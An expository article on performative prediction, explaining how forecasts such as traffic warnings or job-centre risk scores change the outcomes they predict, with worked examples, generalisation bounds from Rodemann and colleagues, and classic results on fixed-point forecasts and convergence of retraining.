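# The trade-off between a predictor's influence on its environment and its ability to learn that environment

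## How a prediction can change what it predicts

A performative prediction influences the outcome it is about. Unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast of congestion can change the outcome, because it sends drivers to other roads. Similarly, a bank that rates an applicant as likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such effects make it impossible to forecast the economy reliably using theory and statistics, and three other economists replied in 1954 that a published forecast can still come true. Machine learning researchers, who fit models to past data to predict new cases, continued to assume that a model does not affect the process that generates its data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) dropped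 that assumption in *Performative Prediction*. They borrowed the word "performative" from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I apologise" performs an action instead of describing it.

Whoever runs a predictive model usually retrains it on new data from people who have already reacted to its earlier predictions. The literature offers four answers to whether a predictor can still learn an environment it changes. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) argue that the more a model changes its data, the less it can learn from them. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasts can match outcomes no matter how strongly they influence them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a predictor can also lower its error by steering, which means changing the outcomes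 instead of fitting them better. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a work on AI safety, treats this possibility as a danger. Others argue that only predictions that reach people can show how people respond to them, and *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) gives conditions under which records of past predictions reveal that response.

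### A routing app and a job centre

In one of Rodemann and colleagues' two cases, a company's routing app predicts a jam on the main road at five o'clock, drivers who see the warning go another way, and the jam does not form. The company then adds the day's speeds to its records, which show the main road flowing freely at five, though it did so only because of the warning. An app can also cause a jam on a road it predicted would be fast. In the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) describe a crowd leaving a concert. The app picks a small country road as the fastest way home, many drivers take it, and it jams.

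The other case is a public job centre that predicts which of its new clients will stay unemployed for a long time. Training places are scarce, so the centre gives them to the clients with the highest predicted risk. If the training works, those clients find jobs sooner, and the records show many high-risk people who did well. The prediction can affect clients who don't know about it because the centre uses it to decide how to treat them, and the centre intends this effect. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) describes the same problem in American school districts that predict which pupils will fail to graduate, where a correct warning looks mistaken afterwards if the pupil gets help and it succeeds.

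A self-negating prediction makes the predicted outcome less likely, as with the jam that never formed and the trained clients, and a self-fulfilling prediction makes it more likely. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) show in *When Predictions Shape Reality* that hospitals have both. A forecast that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted can prompt follow-up care that prevents the readmission. A forecast that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies.

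A prediction can be self-fulfilling even if it was poor when it was made. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people faced the same choice in five consecutive rounds and learned after each round what an AI system had predicted. Although the system never updated, participants' behaviour diverged depending on the policy behind the predictions, which changed how accurate the predictions were. The task was artificial, but the result shows why a rising success rate is weak evidence that a predictor has learned anything.

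### The basic terms

A predictive model has adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. The distribution map, D(θ), gives the probability distribution of the cases the world will produce once someone deploys the model with parameters θ. Each case has features (what the predictor knows beforehand, such as a client's age and work history) and an outcome. In ordinary machine learning, D(θ) is the same for every θ. The map depends only on θ, so deploying the same model at two different times gives the same distribution. When the result also depends on the current state of the world, for instance because drivers have already settled into new habits, Rodemann and colleagues use a transition map, which takes the current distribution and the new model and returns the next distribution.

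A loss function ℓ scores a single prediction, for example by the squared difference between forecast and outcome. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with each case z drawn from D(θ).

Adjusting the model's parameters changes both its predictions and the environment that supplies the cases used to score them.

In practice, nobody sees a whole distribution. The company tries its new app on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area, and the employment service tests a model in Bavaria that it may later use in all of Germany. The people in the trial are the sample, and everyone the model is meant for is the population. Generalisation is how well a model fitted to the sample does on the population. Statisticians normally assume that the sample was drawn at random from the population and that neither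 changes. Performative predictions may change only the sample, as when the app is on trial; only the population, as when the company fits its model to old records and then releases it to everyone; or both.

The response rate is the share of people or units whose data change because of the predictions, m out of n in a sample. Rodemann and colleagues illustrate it with German labour records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one changed feature fourteen days later, a response rate of 3 per cent. Such archives seldom keep the predictions, so a count like this probably includes people whose records would have changed anyway. The response rate matters because Rodemann and colleagues' bounds on generalisation error grow with m/n.

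A predictor is calibrated if events it gives a probability of 30 per cent happen 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A job centre that gave every client the average risk would be calibrated, but its forecasts would be useless for deciding whom to train.

### One published number

Suppose that a job centre's clients are all alike, so that it needs only one forecast: the probability p that a client will stay unemployed. Without training, 80 per cent of them do; with training, 20 per cent. Suppose also that the centre trains a share of its clients equal to the p it publishes. The frequency of staying unemployed is then

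q(p) = 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.8 − 0.6p.

This is an example of a response function, q(p) = a + bp, which gives an event's frequency when the published probability is p. The constant a is the frequency at p = 0. For this centre, publishing p = 0 has the same effect as publishing nothing, because nobody gets training in either case. The slope b measures the prediction's influence. The prediction is self-negating if b is negative, self-fulfilling if b is positive, and has no effect if b is zero.

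The centre looks at its old records, finds that 80 per cent of clients stayed unemployed, and publishes 0.8. It therefore trains 80 clients in every 100, and the frequency falls to

q(0.8) = 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.32.

The forecast fitted the old data exactly but now misses by 48 percentage points. Its average squared error on the old data was 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Its performative risk is 0.32 × 0.2² + 0.68 × 0.8² = 0.448, nearly three times as much. Provided that training never prevents anyone from getting a job, the prediction changes the outcome for 48 in every 100 clients, so the response rate is 0.48.

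With the sign of b reversed, let q(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. Publishing 0.8 now produces a frequency of 0.68, more than three times the 0.2 that publishing zero would produce, but the prediction is still too high. A prediction can therefore be self-fulfilling, in the sense that raising it raises the frequency, without matching the frequency.

Perdomo and colleagues used a straight line earlier, in an example where a biased coin's chance of heads depends on a feature and on the score that the model assigns. That chance is a straight line in the score, and its slope is their parameter ε. Real responses can bend or jump. For example, if the centre had places for only half its clients, its line would go flat at p = 0.5.

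The example also holds the clients' features fixed and lets only their outcomes change, a restriction that Kim and Perdomo call outcome performativity. In general, features can change too. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books in the home to predict success at school.

### Three things a predictor might have to learn

The forecast of 0.8 was exactly right about how clients behave when left to themselves, but badly wrong about how they behaved after it was published. The centre can't infer from either result what would have happened if it had published 0.4. A predictor might have to learn the world as it was before deployment, the world that its deployment produces, or the rule by which the world responds to its predictions.

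An alarm should usually predict what would happen if it were not in use. A monitor in intensive care, for example, should report how likely a patient is to get worse if nobody acts on the monitor. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) calls a model of this risk the baseline predictor. Once the alarm is in use, the records include patients it helped to save, so the recorded risk differs from the baseline risk. The paper calls this difference performative bias. For the job centre, the bias is 0.32 − 0.8 = −0.48. If the centre mistook 0.32 for the risk of untrained clients, it would conclude that they hardly needed training.

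Performative risk, by contrast, is measured in the world that the predictor's deployment produces, and so is calibration once the forecasts are public. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study an expert whose public probability affects the event. They call a prediction a fixed point if it still reflects the expert's beliefs after the expert has made it. The correct value depends on the forecast, and is 0.32 when the centre publishes 0.8. Retraining fits the predictor to data that its previous version influenced, and deploying the new version can change the data again. A predictor is stable if retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged.

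Kim and Perdomo write the rule of response as a function p*(x, ŷ), the probability of the outcome for a person with features x who receives the prediction ŷ. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), which deals with detecting such influence, uses the same function. In the job centre's case, the rule consists of the two numbers a and b. The rule is the most useful thing to know, because anyone who has it can work out the frequency of the outcome before deployment and after any forecast, but it is also the hardest to learn. A frequency of 0.32 after publishing 0.8 fits the line 0.8 − 0.6p, but that observation alone fits equally well a world in which the frequency is always 0.32 and the forecast has no effect. With many features, the function can be so complex that, as Kim and Perdomo concede, learning it may be infeasible.

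Much of the disagreement over whether influence spoils learning depends on which of these targets an author has in mind. Rodemann and colleagues ask how well a model fitted to altered data will perform on both the original population and the population as changed by the model's release. Perdomo's theorem concerns only the world that deployment produces. Researchers who randomise predictions are trying to learn the rule. A centre whose forecasts matched its outcomes perfectly could still have no idea what its clients would have done without training. A proof that forecasts can match outcomes therefore does not refute a claim that influence reduces knowledge of the original population.

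### Outcomes changed and outcomes recorded

Predictions can also distort data without changing anyone's behaviour, by affecting whose outcomes are recorded. A bank sees repayment only on the loans it grants. A court that detains a defendant before trial never finds out whether the defendant would have appeared, which is what a bail-risk score predicts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes such outcomes as censored by the earlier decision. In machine learning, this problem is called selective labels. A closely related problem in medicine has an older name, verification bias. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), it arises when doctors establish the true diagnosis only for the patients they select for a definitive test.

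Retraining can make a model as inaccurate as its design allows even when its predictions don't influence outcomes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example that translates easily into lending. Nine applicants in ten belong to one group and the rest to another, and all of them would repay whatever the model predicts. The model is deliberately crude, with a single parameter that cannot rate both groups highly. Raising the parameter from zero towards its maximum increases the predicted chance of repayment for the small group and lowers it for the large one. If the bank had everyone's outcomes, the best setting would be zero. At any higher setting, the bank lends only to the small group and sees all of them repay. Retraining on those repayments moves the parameter to its maximum, as far as possible from the best setting, and the large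 group gets the lowest rating the model can give.

Fybish and Susnjak's examples show that a single lending model can have both effects. Its records may contain only approved loans, and the higher rates it sets may cause some of the recorded defaults. If recorded defaults fall, either borrowers have become more reliable or the bank has stopped lending to the risky ones, and the bank cannot tell which from the records alone. Correcting for missing outcomes requires information about the people the bank turned away, while correcting for changed outcomes requires a comparison with people the predictions did not reach. The job centre in the example records what happens to every client, so any change in q(p) there comes from changed outcomes.

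## The view that influence makes learning harder

Statistical learning theory provides guarantees that limit how much worse a model can do on new cases than on the cases used to fit it. The usual guarantees fail when predictions change the sample, the population or both. Rodemann and colleagues work out which guarantees remain, and find that they weaken as the predictions change more of the data. Morgenstern and later the economist Robert Lucas had raised related doubts about economic models. Rodemann and colleagues add a formula for how much accuracy may be lost.

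Earlier researchers on performative prediction mostly studied whether repeated retraining converges, and they assumed that the trainer sees the whole population. Rodemann and colleagues assume that the trainer sees only a sample, and they make no assumption about why people respond. Their theorems therefore cover both drivers who choose another road for their own reasons and clients whom a job centre assigns to training. The theorems require only a count of the people whose data changed and a limit on how sharply the world responds. This generality is the main strength of their case, but it also makes the bounds loose.

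### Who reacts, and where the model is judged

In some cases, only the sample reacts to the predictions. When the routing app is on trial in San Francisco, for example, the company wants to know how well a model retrained several times on trial users describes all Bay Area drivers, most of whom have never seen a prediction. The measure is the excess risk, which is the model's average loss on the original population minus the lowest average loss that any model of the same kind could reach on that population.

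The situation is different if only the population reacts, because the company fitted its model to records of traffic from before the release. Rodemann and colleagues therefore judge the model by its performative excess risk, which compares it with the best model for the population as changed by the release. The comparison holds that changed population fixed, so it ignores any change that releasing the other model would have caused.

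When both react, the trainer has a distorted sample and a moving target. In a longer version of this setting, the employment service keeps retraining on data from the whole country after the release, and the excess risk adds up over the rounds.

Other statisticians have compared a model retrained on a sample of people who react to it with one retrained in parallel on the whole reacting population. They showed that when the reactions depend only on the current model, the difference between the two models disappears as the sample grows. A trainer can therefore use a large sample to estimate what retraining on everyone would have produced. The argument that influence harms learning concerns the other comparisons, in which the trainer uses changed data to learn about people who have not reacted yet.

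### Three conditions

In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj extended performative prediction to worlds described by a transition map. Rodemann and colleagues take their three conditions from this line of work.

The first condition is that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that a graph of the average loss against the model's parameters is a bowl that curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least γ. Such a bowl has a single lowest point, and a small change in the data cannot move that point far. The squared error of the job centre's forecast meets the condition with γ = 2. A neural network's loss is generally not strongly convex in its weights, and Rodemann and colleagues concede that the condition is restrictive.

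The second condition limits the response, and it needs a way to measure how far apart two distributions are. Picture 100 clients as 100 points, placed according to their features and outcomes, and a second group of 100 clients as another set of points. The Wasserstein distance of order 1 is the average distance per client that one would have to move the first set to turn it into the second, using the cheapest plan. The distance of order p raises each client's move to the power p before averaging, and takes the p-th root at the end, so a higher order gives more weight to long moves. (In these formulas p is the order of the distance, and no longer a published probability.)

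The job centre's forecast of 0.8 cut the share of clients who stayed unemployed from 80 to 32 per cent. It changed only their outcomes, which count as 1 for staying unemployed and 0 for finding a job. Turning the old distribution into the new one requires moving at least 48 clients in 100 by a distance of 1. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is therefore 0.48 at order 1, and √0.48, or about 0.69, at order 2.

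The condition compares two starting distributions and two models. After the world has responded, the two resulting distributions may be no further apart than

ε × (distance between the starting distributions) + ε × (distance between the models' parameters).

A small change to the model must therefore have a small effect. The job centre meets this condition at order 1 with ε = 0.6, because raising the forecast by one point lowers the frequency by 0.6 points. It fails at order 2, where the distance is the square root of the change in frequency and so shrinks too slowly. A centre that trained everyone with a forecast above 0.5 and nobody with a forecast below it would fail at any order, because moving the forecast from 0.49 to 0.51 would cut the frequency from 80 to 20 per cent.

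The third condition is that the loss is smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a rate of at most κ as the parameters or the data change. Together with the first condition, this ensures that retraining shifts the parameters by at most L = κ/γ times the distance that the data shifted. For squared error κ is also 2, so L = 1. If the recorded frequency falls by 0.48, the refitted forecast falls by 0.48.

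Rodemann and colleagues stress that their demanding assumptions concern the loss and the models, which the trainer chooses and can check. That is true of the first and third conditions, but the second concerns the people who respond, and the trainer cannot know ε before deployment.

### The cost of a changed sample

Theorem 3.7 deals with the setting where only the sample reacts. The trainer draws n cases at random, fits a model and shows its predictions to the people in the sample. At most m of them change in any round. The trainer refits on the changed data and may repeat the cycle, so that the sample changes k times in all. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the excess risk on the original population is no larger than the sum of three terms:

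- Sampling term: c · [log(A/δ) / (Bn)]^(1/ν)
- Response term: c · L · G · (m/n)^(1/p) · D
- Complexity term: (2cF/√n) · [12C + √(2 ln(1/δ))]

The trainer chooses δ, the allowance for an unlucky sample. The number c limits how steeply the loss can change, ν is the number of values that describe one case, D is the greatest possible distance between two cases, and F is the largest prediction any available model can make. A and B are constants, C measures how varied the available models are, and G accounts for repeated rounds.

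The proof reaches these terms by splitting the excess risk into three differences.

1. It compares the retrained model's error on the population with the same model's error on the original sample, as it was before anyone reacted. A random sample comes closer to its population in Wasserstein distance as n grows, and the two errors can differ by at most c times that distance. This gives the sampling term, which can shrink slowly. If five numbers describe each case, halving it takes 2⁵ = 32 times as many cases.

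2. It compares the retrained model with the first one, using the original sample for both. If m of the n people changed, one way to turn the old sample into the new one is to leave everybody else in place and move those m people by at most D each. The average of the p-th powers is then at most (m/n) · D^p, and its p-th root is (m/n)^(1/p) · D. Multiplying by L gives the largest possible shift in the model, and multiplying by c gives the largest possible rise in its loss.

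3. It compares the first model with the best available one. This is the usual price of fitting a model to a limited sample, and the trainer would pay it even if nobody reacted. The price is higher when the models on offer differ greatly from one another, because one of them may then fit the sample by luck.

The factor G enters in the second step. A changed sample produces a changed model, which changes the next sample in turn. By the second condition, each shift is at most r = ε(1 + L) times as large as the one before it. Adding up k shifts gives

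G = 1 + r + r² + … + r^(k−1) = (r^k − 1)/(r − 1),

where the last form requires that r is not 1. After a single change, G = 1.

The job centre shows what the response term describes. Suppose that it has so many clients in its trial that the sampling and complexity terms are negligible. Its first forecast, 0.8, has a squared error of 0.16 on untrained clients, the lowest that any single forecast can reach. Refitting to the records that this forecast produced gives a new forecast of 0.32. On clients in other towns, where nobody has received training, its squared error is

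0.8 × 0.68² + 0.2 × 0.32² = 0.39.

The excess risk is 0.39 − 0.16 = 0.23. With c = 2, L = 1, G = 1, D = 1, p = 1 and a response rate of 0.48, the theorem's limit is 0.96. The excess risk is well below this limit, but it would be just as large with a million clients in the trial. In this example the excess risk equals the square of the response rate, so if half as many clients had changed, it would have been 0.06.

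The trade-off matters in practice because the job centre exists to change outcomes, and every client it helps raises m. If the training works, a larger m benefits the clients but makes it harder to learn from their records how untrained people fare.

### Why a larger sample may not help

As n grows, the sampling and complexity terms shrink towards zero. The response term depends on m/n, so it shrinks only if m grows more slowly than n.

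If 100 people in a sample of 10,000 react, the factor (m/n)^(1/p) at order 2 is √0.01 = 0.1. If the sample grows to a million and 10,000 people react, the factor is still 0.1, but if only 100 react, it falls to 0.01. The number who react could stay at 100 if a company showed predictions to a fixed group of 100 testers and collected the rest of its data from people the predictions did not affect. If the company instead shows predictions to all its users, and roughly the same share respond as the number of users grows, m grows in proportion to n, and collecting more of the same data does not reduce the response term.

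The root also increases the effect of small response rates. At order 2, response rates of 1, 4 and 25 per cent give factors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, whereas at order 1 they would give 0.01, 0.04 and 0.25. To halve the term at order 2, the trainer must cut the response rate to a quarter of its previous value.

Repeated rounds multiply these figures by G. Over five changes of the sample, G is about 13.2 if r = 1.5 and about 1.9 if r = 0.5. The table gives G · (m/n)^(1/2), which appears in the theorem multiplied by c · L · D.

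| Response rate | One change | Five changes, r = 0.5 | Five changes, r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1.32 |
| 4% | 0.20 | 0.39 | 2.64 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.97 | 6.59 |

After five rounds, a response rate of 1 per cent with r = 1.5 gives a larger product than a response rate of 25 per cent with r = 0.5. How strongly one round's changes feed into the next can therefore matter more than how many people change. Any product above 1 could be replaced by 1 without losing information, because two samples can never be further apart than D.

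An example from Brown and colleagues shows where r comes from. A single number d describes the world. After the trainer deploys a model with parameter θ, the next value of d is 1 + εd + εθ, and retraining sets θ to the latest d. Each change in the model is then 2ε times the previous change, which equals ε(1 + L) times because L = 1 here. The model settles down when ε = 0.25, because each change is half the last, but not when ε = 0.75, because each change is one and a half times the last. In general, r is below 1 exactly when Brown and colleagues' condition for retraining to converge holds, and G then stays below 1/(1 − r) however often the trainer retrains. If r is 1 or more, G grows without limit, and a trainer who adds rounds as the sample grows needs m/n to fall fast enough to offset that growth.

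### When the population reacts as well

Releasing the model to everyone adds two sources of error. It moves the population away from the one the sample represented, and it changes which model would be best. Theorem 3.10 accounts for both by adding a term to the earlier bound that grows with s^(1/p), where s is the share of the population that reacts.

The trainer does not know s before the release, so Rodemann and colleagues estimate it from the sample. If 400 of 10,000 trial users react, the estimate is 4 per cent, and a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion gives an upper limit of 4.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. This limit allows only for chance. It does not account for the possibility that drivers in San Francisco, who were not randomly selected from the Bay Area, may respond more or less than drivers elsewhere. A company that fits its model to old records and releases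 it without a trial has no m to count, so it must estimate s some other way.

Theorem 3.16 extends the bound to a model that the trainer keeps refitting after release, using data from the whole population. Each round can add at most c · L · s^(1/p) · D to the total, with s replaced by its upper limit, so the bound on the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Full access to the population removes the sampling problem, but each model is still fitted to data that the previous model influenced, and the population changes again when the new model is released.

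### The worst case: opposite reactions

A company that has run a trial knows how well its model did on the trial users after they reacted, but not how much worse the model could do on the public after the public reacts. Theorem 3.13 bounds this difference, called the performative generalisation gap. The theorem also requires that every available model's predictions change gradually with the features. A companion theorem replaces this condition with a weaker one.

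Because Rodemann and colleagues assume so little about the response, they know only that the sample and the population have each moved by no more than some distance ρ. The gap is largest if the population has moved to wherever the model does worst, and the sample to wherever it does best:

gap ≤ (highest risk within ρ of the original population) − (lowest risk within ρ of the original sample).

The predictions are self-fulfilling in the sample but self-negating in the population. In the routing example, drivers in San Francisco trust the app and behave in ways that confirm its predictions, while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area do the opposite.

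Suppose that a job centre publishes a forecast that each client has a 0.8 probability of staying unemployed, and that the forecast can change the outcomes of at most 10 clients in 100, in an unknown direction. Before publication, 80 per cent stay unemployed in both the sample and the population, and the squared error is 0.16 in each. In the worst case, the share rises to 90 per cent in the sample, where the error falls to 0.10, and falls to 70 per cent in the population, where the error rises to 0.22. The centre would see its forecast improve during the trial on the sample, but after release to the population the error would be more than twice the trial figure, even if the sample had been perfectly representative at the start.

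Rodemann and colleagues express the two reactions as two optimisation problems:

- Self-negating population (min-max): choose θ to minimise the highest risk among all distributions within ρ of the population.
- Self-fulfilling sample (min-min): choose θ to minimise the lowest risk among all distributions within ρ of the sample.

In the min-max problem, a cautious trainer prepares for the most damaging response. Statisticians call this distributionally robust optimisation. In the min-min problem, the data move towards the model while the trainer moves the model towards the data. Training error falls because the model and the data have adapted to each other, so a low error may be no evidence of how the model will perform on anyone outside the sample. Rodemann and colleagues call this an empirical echo chamber. Retraining on a sample that fulfils the model's predictions amounts to solving the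 min-min problem, but a model fit for release would have to do well on the min-max problem.

The second condition restricts how often this can happen. If the sample and the population follow the same transition map and receive the same model, the part of the condition that depends on the models' parameters is zero. After reacting, the sample and the population can then be at most ε times as far apart as they were before, and for a large random sample that distance was already small. They cannot react in opposite ways, so the worst case needs either a small sample or two groups that follow different rules. For example, people who volunteer to test an app may trust it more than the public does, and job centres in one region may have better training courses than those in another. In such cases, a larger trial with the same kind of people would not reduce the danger, because they respond differently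 from the population.

### Keeping the first model and the later data

Corollary 3.11 contains advice, derived from the bounds, for a trainer who has already run several rounds on a sample that reacts to predictions. Its first part is that the first fitted model has the tightest guarantee. That model comes from the only sample that no prediction had influenced, and every further round adds a positive amount to G, so the bound on the performative excess risk can only rise.

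The second part uses the later samples, which are worse for fitting a model but show how many people respond. The trainer needs to know this to predict how far the population will move. Theorem 3.10 uses the round with the most changes, while the corollary pools all the rounds.

Suppose 10,000 trial users go through five rounds, in which 400, 300, 250, 200 and 350 of them change. Using only the largest count gives an upper limit of 4.3 per cent for the population's response rate. Pooling the rounds gives 1,500 changes in 50,000 observations, or 3 per cent, with an upper limit of 3.1 per cent. At order 2, pooling lowers the part of the bound that depends on the population's response by about 15 per cent. The trainer would release the first model and use the later rounds only to calculate that model's guarantee.

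The calculation treats the 50,000 observations as independent, although they come from the same 10,000 people, and someone who changes route in one round may well do so again in the next. It also assumes that users respond to every model at the same rate. In the first round, 4 per cent of users changed route in response to the first model. If the public responds to that model as the trial users did, the pooled limit of 3.1 per cent is too low. A trainer who intends to release the first model therefore has reason to give the first round more weight than the corollary does.

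The model with the tightest guarantee also need not have the smallest error. The job centre's first forecast, 0.8, misses by 48 points after its release. If the centre instead releases the retrained forecast, 0.32, it trains fewer clients and the frequency becomes 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.608, a miss of 29 points. The performative excess risk is 0.23 for the first forecast and 0.08 for the second. For untrained clients, the first forecast is better because it is exactly right about them, while the second is far too low. The centre could calculate these errors only because it knew the response function. Without that function, the bounds give the centre a reason to prefer the first forecast, but it cannot use them to determine which forecast will miss by less after release.

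## The view that accurate prediction survives influence

Morgenstern argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast makes it wrong, because people who read it change their plans. If the forecaster allows for their reaction and publishes a corrected figure, they react to the correction as well, and so on without end. Morgenstern compared this to Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Professor Moriarty by train. Holmes plans to travel to Dover, expects Moriarty to catch him there, and decides to get off at an earlier station. Moriarty can foresee that decision, so Holmes has a reason to stay on the train. The economist Ludwig von Mises gives another example in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*. If people hear in May that a boom will last until December, they try to sell before December, and the boom ends early.

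### Forecasts that come true

The job centre's first forecast, 0.8, misses by 48 percentage points, and its retrained forecast, 0.32, misses by 29. A forecast of 0.5 would not miss at all. The centre would train half its clients, and the frequency of staying unemployed would be

q(0.5) = 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

This forecast is a fixed point. It already accounts for the reaction it causes, so the forecaster has no reason to revise it and Morgenstern's regress never starts. For a linear response q(p) = a + bp, the fixed point is p = a/(1 − b), as long as b is not 1.

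In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani proved that such a forecast exists under much weaker assumptions, and Herbert Simon did the same in an article on election polls that year. If the resulting frequency is plotted against the published forecast, a forecast comes true where the curve meets the diagonal, because the two numbers are equal there. At a forecast of 0 the curve cannot lie below the diagonal, since no frequency is negative, and at a forecast of 1 it cannot lie above the diagonal, since no frequency exceeds 1. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the economists used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this reasoning to more dimensions. The proof holds whether a poll draws voters towards the leading candidate or towards the one who is behind.

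Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events lies in private prediction, where the forecaster keeps the forecast secret. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to calculate the fixed point, the forecaster must also know the whole response function, including how far people believe the forecast. Suppose the job centre's staff only half trust the forecast and train a share p/2 of their clients. The response becomes 0.8 − 0.3p, and the fixed point moves to 0.615. A forecaster who assumed full trust would publish 0.5, but 65 per cent of clients would stay unemployed.

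Palacio-Vera's model, in which people revise their expectations after each error, gives a more favourable result. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be crowded. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If a significant share of the group are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how much people believe the forecast. In a group of trackers who fully believe the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even where no correct private forecast is possible. For example, a forecast of a bank run causes one, and a forecast of calm keeps depositors calm. Both forecasts are fixed points, so a forecaster who aims only for accuracy has no reason to prefer either.

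The graph argument fails if the response jumps. If the job centre trains everyone when the forecast is above 0.5 and nobody otherwise, the frequency is 0.8 for forecasts up to 0.5 and 0.2 for higher ones, so no single forecast comes true. Barrow (1998) made a related objection to Simon's proof in *In short*, a letter to *Times Higher Education*, arguing that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete things such as choices. In a large electorate this matters little if voters change their minds at different forecast values. When each change moves the result by one vote in a million, some forecast is right to within a millionth. The objection is serious when many people, or one official deciding for them, act on the same cut-off.

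Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied an exchange economy under uncertainty. He found that here too, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

The Lucas critique, published in 1976, raised a problem for economists who use statistical models to compare policies. The models' equations describe how people behaved under past policies, and people behave differently once they expect a new one. A job centre that has only ever published a forecast of 0.8 has the same problem predicting how people would respond to 0.5. Even if it knows that a correct forecast exists, it has to find it by trying others.

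### Finding the forecast by retraining

The simplest way to search is to retrain, using each observed value as the next forecast. The job centre publishes 0.8 and observes 0.32, publishes 0.32 and observes 0.608, and then observes 0.435, 0.539 and 0.477 in the next three rounds. Each forecast lies on the other side of 0.5 from the one before and is only 0.6 times as far away. The corrections are endless, as Morgenstern described, but they shrink towards zero. The forecasts converge to 0.5, where retraining changes nothing, so 0.5 is the stable predictor.

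In 1963 the philosopher Roger Buck took Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem to mean that correct public prediction is possible if the corrections converge in this way. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani called this a tempting mistake, because a correct forecast can exist even when successive corrections lead away from it.

Suppose the centre trains nobody at forecasts up to 0.3 and everybody at forecasts from 0.7, and raises the trained share evenly in between. Between those two points the response is q(p) = 1.25 − 1.5p, and a forecast of 0.5 still comes true. But if the centre starts at 0.52, retraining gives successive forecasts of 0.47, 0.545, 0.433, 0.601, 0.348 and 0.728. At 0.728 the centre trains everybody and observes 0.2. It then publishes 0.2, trains nobody and observes 0.8, and from then on the forecast alternates between 0.2 and 0.8. The corrections grow like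 this whenever the slope at the fixed point is steeper than −1.

The same threshold appears in economics when people reason about one another's forecasts instead of waiting for data. Desgranges and Gauthier (2012), in *Asymmetric information and rationalizability*, study a linear model in which forecasts of an outcome determine it. If the outcome's sensitivity to the forecasts is below one, and everyone knows this and knows that the others know it, such reasoning leads to a single outcome. If most people know the sensitivity but the rest think it might exceed one, the same reasoning can justify several outcomes.

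Perdomo and colleagues extended the condition to models with many parameters. Suppose that two versions of a model differ by a distance d. The data they produce differ by at most ε × d, where ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. Refitting turns that difference in the data into a difference between the new models of at most κ/γ times as much, where κ is the smoothness limit on the loss and γ its minimum curvature. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two versions by at most εκ/γ. If

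ε < γ/κ,

this factor is below 1, and retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. For the job centre's squared error, κ and γ are both 2, so the factor is 0.6, exactly the rate at which its corrections shrink. The condition is weaker than the one Brown and colleagues need for a world with a memory, because here the data depend only on the current model.

Perdomo and colleagues also give an upper limit on the number of rounds that retraining takes. For the job centre to get from 0.8 to within 0.01 of the stable forecast, the limit is nine rounds, and it actually takes seven.

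Every one of the conditions is necessary. In one counterexample, the trainer chooses θ between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is proportional to yθ. For a given outcome, this loss is a straight line with no curvature, so its lowest point is at one end of the range. If the outcome is positive, the best fit is −1. That makes the next outcome negative, so the next best fit is 1. Retraining keeps alternating between −1 and 1 however weak the influence is, unless it starts exactly at the stable value of zero.

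With limited data, the guarantee applies only if ε is below half the previous limit, which rules out the job centre. Even then, it ensures only that the model gets near the stable one. Halving the remaining distance can take 2ᵐ times as many new cases in each round, where m is the number of values that describe one case.

The trainer can also take small steps instead of refitting fully each time. At each step, the trainer adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the current data and ignores how the change will affect future data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this method also converges to a stable model if the influence is weak enough. In AI safety, *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson) connects training that ignores influence to fixed points for an "oracle", an AI system that answers questions and can affect the world through its answers.

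### A method that allows jumps

Many decisions use cut-offs. School counsellors, for example, may give extra attention to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below a fixed level. A small change in the prediction can then cause a large change in the outcome, which the condition on ε rules out. Perdomo's theorem does not need that condition. It assumes that people's features x come from a fixed distribution and that the outcome y stays within a fixed range, but y may depend on x and the published prediction p in any way.

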